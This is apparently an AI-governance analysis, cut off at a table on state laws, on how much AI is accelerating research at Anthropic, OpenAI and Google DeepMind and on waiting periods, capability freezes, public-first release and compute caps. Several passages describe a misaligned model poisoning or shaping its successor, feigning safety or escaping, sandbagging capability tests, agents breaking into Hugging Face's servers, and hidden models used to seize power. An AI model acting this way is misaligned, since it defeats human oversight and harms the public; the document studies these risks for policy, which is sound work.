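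A randomised trial gives a better idea of how much a newer model helps. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A developer using Fable 5 internally would have had roughly this advantage over a rival using Opus 4.6, at least on this task. The advantage for research as a whole is probably smaller, because AI is particularly good at tasks with a clear score.

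Rivals may have strong unreleased models of their own. Liberty argues that if they don't, what matters is whether the leader's private advantage grows faster than its methods spread. By the time rivals can use one model, the leader may be working with the next. For example, OpenAI announced on 8 September, days after Astra's release, that a much more capable model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mink adds in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that large budgets for running agents could widen such a lead.

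### Code, running time and tasks

Code is the easiest output to count. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-postponed repairs.

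Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models to estimate what eight times the code meant for research output. All of them suggested that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if code quality had not changed. Others at METR disagreed. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

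Models perform best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In a more open-ended project, AI agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

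Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and another rater might distinguish leading from assisting differently. The rise is more convincing than the exact figure, because changes in the rating standard are unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

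OpenAI measured effort instead. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, Fortune reported. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether its experiment fails or leads to a discovery. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Researchers who ran experiments were also running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

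OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged the results. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity.

In a stricter test from the company's November update, agents finished 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run trained models. An "intern" may therefore still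 fail at half a day's work alone, even if it can sometimes do several days' work with guidance.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to the news site Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and the company attributed one unusually high score, for Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. In late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The index is better evidence than the interview about progress up to October, but AI may have begun to make more difference since then.

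### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed whether the models themselves were improving faster. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training, computing power and staffing. The team also interviewed about 15 employees but did not use the unreleased models.

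Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the index rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, most of which fitted the data about as well.

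METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make comparisons with their models misleading.

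METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that there had been a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The newer unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, so withholding them hid some of the best evidence that progress was accelerating.

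Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the conclusion. It helps that, according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. The index alone would justify less confidence, especially as models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks.

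METR also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. This was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR thought causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation.

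AI contributed mostly by helping people. METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

### Labour and computing power

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

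Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress here means the rate at which a developer finds better methods. Labour is research work by people or AI, and compute is the computing power for experiments. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each exponent measures how strongly progress depends on that input. Both exponents are below 1, so doubling only one input less than doubles progress. Doubling both inputs doubles progress.

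The formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold increase in labour means all of the staff's work, including thinking and meetings, goes four times as fast. Speeding up only the coding by that much would be a much smaller gain. With the same computing power, four times the labour gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times the progress.

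| Labour | Computing power for experiments | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2.1 times |
| Unchanged | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 12 times | Unchanged | 3.9 times |

The exponents are assumptions, and the formula may fail when one input grows much faster than the other. For example, a researcher with 50 ideas and only enough chips to test five gains little from another 50 ideas.

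Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that doubling the rate at which models improve requires a much larger gain in labour than the formula first suggests. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. Suppose that in an ordinary year each of these improves models by a factor of 3, for a total of 9. At twice the rate, the total for a year is 81 (9 × 9). If training power still contributes only 3, better methods have to contribute 27 (3 × 3 × 3), so methods have to improve three times as fast.

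Cotra allows for a gain in methods of two to three times, and assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Each exponent is then 0.5, so labour must increase by the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because the easiest improvements are made first. This is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring, since her calculation depends on several rough assumptions and the poll measured how fast people felt they were working.

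### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, explain that before the final training run, companies test ideas at different scales, generate data and train models that they never release.

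Tadepalli argues that if AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, the company has a strong incentive to provide more computing power for testing them. If AI doubles the labour and the company responds by doubling its computing power for experiments, progress doubles, because the extra labour multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the extra computing power by 2^0.45, or about 1.37.

By this estimate, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain. If that gain makes up the 80% of Anthropic's acceleration that METR attributed to AI, then AI directly accounts for 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, of the acceleration. Computing power accounts for another 36%, and the remaining 20% has other causes.

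The assumption that computing power for experiments grew as fast as labour is the weak point. Anthropic was short of chips for much of the year and had to divide them between research, training and customers. If AI had raised labour fourfold but computing power for experiments had grown by only 50%, about 81% of the combined gain would come from labour, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be about 65%. Choosing between these figures requires a record of how much computing power Anthropic used for experiments over the year.

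The two shares also depend on what each person wants to explain. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, then without AI it would have lost the gains from both AI and the added chips, and METR's 80% is reasonable. If Anthropic had kept AI but been unable to add chips, it would have lost only part of the gain. Tadepalli's split is more useful for deciding what to restrict, and he concludes that it strengthens the case for rules limiting the computing power used for research.

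### Which measures bear on risk

The speed at which models improve matters mainly because it affects how much time everyone else has to prepare. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, a security project that takes a year has to protect models that would previously have taken two years to arrive. Testers and governments face the same problem, whether the speedup comes from AI, extra chips or better hiring.

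The share of work that AI leads affects a different risk, that people will no longer understand how the next model works or be able to correct it. Every project a model leads also gives it a chance to corrupt its successor. This risk can grow even if progress does not accelerate, for instance if a company hands work to models because they are cheaper. A company could also move twice as fast by buying chips while its own researchers still led all the work.

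The amount of code written is the weakest guide to either risk. It mainly shows how much code needs review. An engineer who merges eight times as much code cannot read it as carefully as before, and Anthropic now has a Claude model check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws.

Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra explains that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI has to be a plausible explanation for the doubling. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. If Tadepalli is right that extra chips explain much of the gain, Anthropic has more room to argue that it has not crossed the threshold, even though its models are improving just as quickly.

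In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

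## Slowing the use of withheld models in AI research

A developer can still use a model it withholds from customers to speed up work on the next one. To slow that work, the developer or a government has to restrict what happens inside the company. Amodei argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A delay of that length is a rough target for judging the four rules in the table.

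| Rule | What it forbids | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a new model for AI research until a fixed time has passed | Using unfinished checkpoints; splitting one large advance into many small ones |
| Capability freeze | Using any model above a set level of ability for AI research | Making a model do badly on the tests; giving a permitted model better tools and more computing power |
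| Public-first rule | Using a model to build its successor before the public has it | Releasing a slow, expensive or heavily filtered version |
| Compute cap | Spending more than a set share of computing power on making models more capable | Labelling the work as something else; having another company do it |

### Waiting periods

In November, Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. He considered routine uses such as filtering data unremarkable, but thought it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor without human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between the two, he proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compared the waiting period to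 a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

Anthropic has promised to experiment with such a wait, lasting only 14 days, for each model that advances the frontier. It calls this a small first step. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise.

A company could weaken such a rule without openly breaking it. Anthropic's 14 days begin when training ends, so a developer could use a nearly finished checkpoint during the last stage of training. Amodei's legal version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and a developer might reach the same level through a series of improvements, none significant alone. Unless the rule forbade it, the new model could also produce training data for an older one that staff were free to use.

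A company might also comply fully and lose very little. If it would have spent two weeks testing a model before giving it research work, a 14-day wait adds no delay. Staff can use the time to prepare experiments for the new model to run on day 15.

### Projected delays

Most of the published projections come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projected how far waiting periods would delay two milestones: an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research, and an AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work.

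Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model, however small, so splitting an advance into smaller ones would not avoid the wait. The projection for 14 days assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid acceleration, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All of Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions.

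*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how long a cap of 15% on the computing power spent on capabilities would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. The cap would again start in January 2027.

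| Restraint | What it delays | Projected delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
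| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The two sets of figures for waiting periods agree fairly well, but both rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. If that modelling is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets are wrong. The comparison between a wait and a cap is also rough because the milestones differ.

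Even so, the delays from these waits fall far short of Amodei's extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's projection, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would take a wait of nearly six months. The wait might need to be longer, because the rate was 2.6 days for the 14-day wait and so seems to fall as waits get longer. The agency in Amodei's proposal could impose a six-month wait only by using its discretion to double or triple the starting period.

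Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considered 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had understood Amodei to be offering to slow down to 50 km/h, but now thought the offer was closer to 85. Häggström optimistically supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would delay research by only 84 days, even if it stopped completely during each wait.

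Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run has the smallest projected effect in the table, 2 to 3 days, although it is at least three times as long as the 14-day wait. The delay happens once, while the wait applies to every new frontier model. Research also continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low. The delay was mainly meant to gain time for work on security and alignment, which the estimate does not measure.

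### Why waiting buys little time

While a new model is withheld, researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, and Gould and Bostock point out that it is only slightly behind the new one. Using the older model slows progress only a little under the formula that Tadepalli used, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Suppose the newest model lets a company's researchers do four times as much work as without AI, and the previous model lets them do three times as much. Using the previous model instead multiplies the rate of progress by (3/4)^0.55, or about 0.85, so progress slows by about 15%. If the company finishes a new model every four months and waits 60 days before using each one in research, it relies on the older model about half the time. Its average loss is then about 7%, or nearly four weeks of progress a year.

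If the company keeps using its newest model but has only a quarter of the computing power for experiments, the rate of progress is multiplied by (1/4)^0.45, or about 0.54. Progress is then about 46% slower for as long as the cap lasts. By the same formula, banning AI from research altogether would slow progress only slightly more, by about 53%, because labour would fall to a quarter of its current level.

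The formula probably understates the effect of a cap. It treats labour and computing power as separate, but AI agents run on chips too, so a tight cap would also leave the company with fewer agents. A cap that covered large training runs would also slow the next model in a way the formula leaves out.

A wait slows progress more when each model is much better than the last. If the newest model multiplied labour by 40 and the previous one by 20, falling back to the previous one would slow progress by about 32% instead of 15%. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes this as an advantage of restricting which models may do research. The restriction has the largest effect if AI improves itself very quickly, which is also the most dangerous case. People who doubt that AI will improve itself so quickly have less reason to object, since they should expect the rule to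 slow progress only slightly.

### Capability freezes

A waiting period lets each model into research eventually, whereas a freeze keeps out every model above a set level of ability for as long as the rule lasts. If the limit were set at the ability of a company's current best model, the freeze might not slow research at first, but later models could not speed it up further. Suppose the permitted model multiplies labour by four and, some years later, the best model would multiply it by 12. The company's progress would be about 45% slower than it could have been, and the loss would grow with each new model.

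In August, the AI Futures Project proposed letting companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. The capability of permitted models would rise over time but stay well behind the frontier. The group thought the US could feasibly freeze the permitted level permanently on its own only if that level were fairly high, because other countries would continue to advance.

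How long the US could keep such a rule without falling behind China is disputed. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because Chinese companies currently benefit from distilling US models and using US methods and would slow down too. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US lead in computing power, about nine to one, matters more. As AI does more of the research, extra chips work increasingly like extra researchers, which would help the US regain speed later. Parrack acknowledges that this advantage could weaken if export controls fail.

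A freeze also needs a reliable test of ability. The AI Futures Project suggests a general index of capabilities, with some tests kept private so that companies cannot prepare for them. A company might still train its model to do badly on tests of AI research skill. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Even with an honest company, a limit near the frontier would be hard to set using tests on which the best models already score near the maximum.

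A model's age is easier to check than its ability, but a rule based on age wouldn't stop a company from making an old model much more useful by giving it better tools, running it for longer or putting thousands of copies on the same problem. The company can also train the old model further, perhaps on answers from the new one. Auditors would need to decide how much further training makes it a new model, as they would with checkpoints during a testing period.

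Waits and freezes both require auditors to decide what counts as AI research. Using a banned model to write code for an experiment clearly counts. Using it to repair the software that manages the company's chips is harder to classify, because faster software helps every later experiment. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Dropping them would seriously hinder safety researchers, who would lose access to the strongest model just when they needed to study it.

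### The gap between internal and public models

The third rule would make a company release a model before using it to build the next one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's waiting period but wants the public to have the model during it, so no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research, with no minimum period.

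Brinton also used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to measure how far the best public model was behind the best internal one on each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.

Model 2's 1.5-point lead over Mythos 5 amounted to roughly a month's progress. If the same rate applies, the average gap was a little over three months. This is a rough figure for one company, and it may be too low. METR dated each internal model from when most employees could use it, but small teams could have had some models earlier.

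Patel expects the gap to widen. If AI progress speeds up, a three-month delay will mean a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that does not help research, such as building classifiers, designing interfaces and training the model to make good presentations. A company racing towards superintelligence may decide that the revenue isn't worth the distraction. Patel adds that if each release threatens more people's jobs, companies may keep new models private to avoid provoking the public or the government.

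### The case for releasing first

A public-first rule would give outsiders a chance to find a model's faults before it could pass them on to a successor. Millions of users try things that a company's testers would not think of, and outside researchers could study the model without asking permission. In 2026, real work exposed misbehaviour that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests had missed. If public use were the first large trial, such misbehaviour could surface before the model had access to its successor's training data or the company's safety tests.

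*Beware delaying public deployment* describes how misalignment might spread between models before release. A company uses a misaligned model to automate its research, and the model shapes the aims of a more capable successor. The company tests the successor carefully before release, but by then it may be able to appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people deciding its future or escape. A resulting disaster might happen after release, but the best opportunity to prevent it came when the earlier model started doing research.

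Less secrecy would have other benefits. Governments and the public would see what AI could do before companies used it to build something stronger, and no company's leaders could have sole use of a far superior model for long. Brinton thinks secrecy also needlessly worsens the race between companies. Presumably a company that cannot see its rivals' best models has more reason to assume it is behind. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers access for selected partners a poor substitute, because it loses most of these benefits.

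Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous for the public must also be too dangerous for AI research. If a company's monitors cannot catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, he sees no reason to trust them to catch it poisoning its successor's training data. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) restates this as an argument that a company should take the smaller risk of release before the larger risk of self-improvement.

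This argument is persuasive when the worry is that the model may be misaligned or poorly monitored, but less so when the worry is misuse. A perfectly obedient model could be too dangerous to release because it would help a terrorist who got past its filters, yet a few vetted researchers could safely use it to test new training methods. Misuse and misalignment also require different monitors, since a classifier trained to recognise questions about viruses may be useless at finding subtle sabotage in code, and vice versa. A company could therefore have good reasons to withhold a model from the public but still trust it with some research.

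### Misuse, rivals and filtered releases

Patel doesn't want companies to release models without safeguards. He would let them take time to build classifiers and monitors, and would let them use an unfiltered model for research if the public had a filtered version. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable were also in public use.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so under this rule it could have started using Mythos 5 for AI research 90 days later, on 7 September. If the 90 days had started again when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the date would have been 29 September. The rule would have barred Anthropic from ever using the unreleased Mythos Preview to build a successor, though its staff had been using that model since February.

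Filtering reduces the danger of misuse, but it also limits what the public can learn about a model. Fable 5's filters meant that ordinary users could discover little about its abilities in biology and chemistry. They could still find out whether it cheated on programming tasks or ignored instructions, which is more relevant to whether it can be trusted as a researcher. A company could technically comply with the rule by releasing a version so slow, expensive or restricted that hardly anyone used it. To prevent this, the law would need to specify a minimum level of access, and perhaps a minimum number of users.

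A public-first rule would also encourage hasty releases. A company would have to release a model before using it in research, so in a close race it would have a strong reason to decide that its safeguards were ready. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic's November pause in releases would have kept it from using the new models in research as well as from selling them, which might have made the pause harder to accept. The government would face a similar choice whenever it blocked a release, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

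*Beware delaying public deployment* concludes that delaying release probably reduces the danger from misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over the next few years, and is probably harmful in the long run because society gets less practice at defending itself. The balance also differs between threats. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous biology questions hinders defenders less than refusing dangerous cybersecurity questions. The post suggests that the best policy against misuse alone might be to keep public access well behind the strongest models and give defenders a long head start. That would be expensive and require great discipline, and a sudden large release later could catch society unprepared.

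The other objection is that release helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or distil it. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, because it would speed up AI development generally and shrink the lead that the leader could otherwise use to be careful. Patel suggests that released models could refuse to do frontier AI research, and Anthropic has begun trying to block such requests. But some AI research looks like ordinary programming, so filters would either miss a lot of it or annoy many customers.

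Even Brinton does not think a public-first rule would slow AI enough by itself. Without Patel's 90-day wait, a company could release a model and use it for research on the same day. The rule would mainly make progress visible, which helps only if somebody acts on what they see.

### Compute caps

A compute cap lets a company use any model but limits the computing power available for making models more capable. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a company that uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities and about a fifth for serving customers. In their example of a slower company, 20% goes to capabilities and 51% to customers. Much of the rest goes to safety research and the classifiers that check for misuse.

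The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and which model or data it used. It would convert the time on different kinds of chip into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. Training stronger models, generating data for them and running experiments to improve methods would all count towards the cap, as would any agents helping with that work. Safety research would count too if it made models noticeably more capable. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the totals and descriptions.

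The AI Futures Project's August proposal would instead set minimum shares of computing power for uses other than capabilities research. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. To discourage companies from passing off capabilities work as safety research, they would have to publish the results and most of the code of their safety research, so competitors would get any disguised capabilities work free. The group still assumed that safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, making the effective share 10%.

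A company under a cap could pay another firm to generate training data, or train its next model on conversations with customers. The computing power used for either would not count towards the cap. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. The company could also produce a large stock of data before the cap began. On the website that sets out the full compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that basic record-keeping would not stop a company determined to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15%, the most the rule allows, might be using 21%, which is 40% over the limit.

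The cap would also loosen as the company grew. Cutting capabilities work from 66% to 15% of computing power reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If the company doubled its total computing power every year, capabilities work would be back to its original amount in a little over two years without breaking the rule. Serving more customers would help the company pay for the chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a stricter design with a hard cap on total computing power for research, a progressive tax below the cap and a limit on the size of any single training run. The limit on single runs would catch some cheating, because a very large run is harder to hide than many small experiments.

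Waits and freezes need similar records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a company can get around almost any restriction on research by doing the banned work on computers that nobody monitors. An auditor might confirm that a new model did no research on the company's main machines while a copy did research on rented chips elsewhere. Checking dates is therefore enough only if the auditor knows about all the computers the company uses.

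Companies could recover some of the revenue lost to a cap by selling much of the freed computing power to customers. Anthropic was short of computing power for customers in 2026, so it would probably have had buyers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research may also be worth considering. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two approaches in an economic model that limits how much customers may lose and how long a rule may delay any capability.

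Taking computing power from customers did not change when new capabilities arrived, but the company knew more about safety by then. A large early safety effort using this computing power reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the chance assumed at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that safety may not depend mainly on slowing down, but the result rests on guesses about how much extra computing power improves safety. More chips will help less if safety researchers mostly need time to think or need to watch a model in use for months.

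### Capping computing power or blocking internal use

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) tentatively judged caps about as good as waits and freezes, or slightly better. They were responding to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who prefers to slow AI by blocking internal use of new models. Hubinger mostly has in mind blocks that depend on an assessment of the model's risk, whereas Lifland and Dean compared the rules without such assessments.

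A cap slows research immediately, whereas a wait or freeze has its main effect later, once new models are much better researchers than old ones. That may be too late if the company has already reached dangerous capabilities by then. But the AI Futures Project sees a drawback in a constant cap, which provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time near the end, when the risks are greater and the models are more useful for safety research.

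Under a 15% cap, a company could still have its newest and least understood model design the next one. The work would go more slowly, but the model could corrupt its successor just as thoroughly. A wait or freeze on internal use leaves the work to an older model instead, which staff have had longer to study and which is probably less capable of hidden sabotage.

The argument for Hubinger's preference is strongest in a case that the AI Futures Project itself describes, in which staff catch a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor. Slowing the company down would help a little, but the obvious response would be to stop using that model until the problem was fixed. Unlike a fixed cap, a block that depends on a risk assessment would require this, provided that the assessors notice the problem and have the authority to act.

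That condition is the main source of disagreement. Assessors have to make uncertain judgements under pressure from companies with a lot of money at stake, and a government could use the same discretion to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap applies equally to every company, and auditors can more easily show that a company has broken it. Lifland therefore disagrees with Amodei about blocking models that reach dangerous levels without matching improvements in safety, and thinks caps are more promising for now.

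Leaving politics aside, Lifland and Dean would combine a cap, for its immediate slowdown, with a wait or freeze, for its lasting protection. They consider the two close enough in value that supporters should concentrate on one if it proved much easier to introduce. Amodei's proposal has an advantage here, because a leading company has already agreed to try a short version, while no developer has yet announced a cap. But Larsen and Dean do not expect even the year gained from a 15% cap to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to negotiate a more durable arrangement, including an international one.

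## Letting outsiders check a model they cannot use

Waiting periods, freezes and compute caps all depend on someone outside the company knowing what happens inside it. Outsiders can learn about a released model by using it, but they know only what the company chooses, or is legally required, to tell them about an internal model.

Outsiders sometimes see damage before they know what caused it. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in to its servers five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Delaney and colleagues think that regular, detailed reports may be one of the few ways to identify such risks before anyone gets hurt.

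### How a hidden model could concentrate power

A person who wants to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Thousands of copies of an obedient model could do much of that work instead. A chief executive with sole access to such a model could use it to trade on financial markets, plan lobbying campaigns, look for compromising information about regulators or break into rivals' computers. From outside, much of this might look like ordinary business success. The executive could also have a later model trained to secretly favour the company, then sell it to governments that rely on its advice.

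Government officials could also misuse an unreleased model. Stix and colleagues note that AI companies might merge with government projects or come under partial state control, and think most dangers of internal use would remain. A head of government with exclusive access to a far stronger model could use it to watch opponents or to replace civil servants who would refuse illegal orders.

A company would need a large lead to turn a private advantage into lasting power. Brinton's figures suggest that Anthropic's best public model was only about three months behind its best internal one in 2026, which leaves little time to do that. The danger grows if AI research speeds up, because the company then gains more from each month of secrecy.

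Stix and colleagues recommend written rules on who may use the strongest models and for what, with levels of access based on need and perhaps security clearance. Two bodies inside the company would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules through monitoring and human review. These measures would work well against a rogue employee but much less well against a chief executive who appoints both bodies and can change the rules.

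Restraining the people at the top requires safeguards they do not control, such as usage logs they cannot edit, legal protection for staff who report misuse, and outsiders who know the model exists. Stix and colleagues propose sharing details of a model's abilities and safety measures with selected staff and government agencies. This helps guard against misuse by executives, but it could make misuse by officials easier if the only outsiders who know about the model work for the same president or prime minister. Telling a legislature, several agencies and an independent evaluator would be safer.

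### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal directly with internal use. California's *SB 53* was enacted on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, and has been in force since January. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains similar duties and, according to the trade publication The Paypers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, the duty to report on internal use applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The third set, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

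| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
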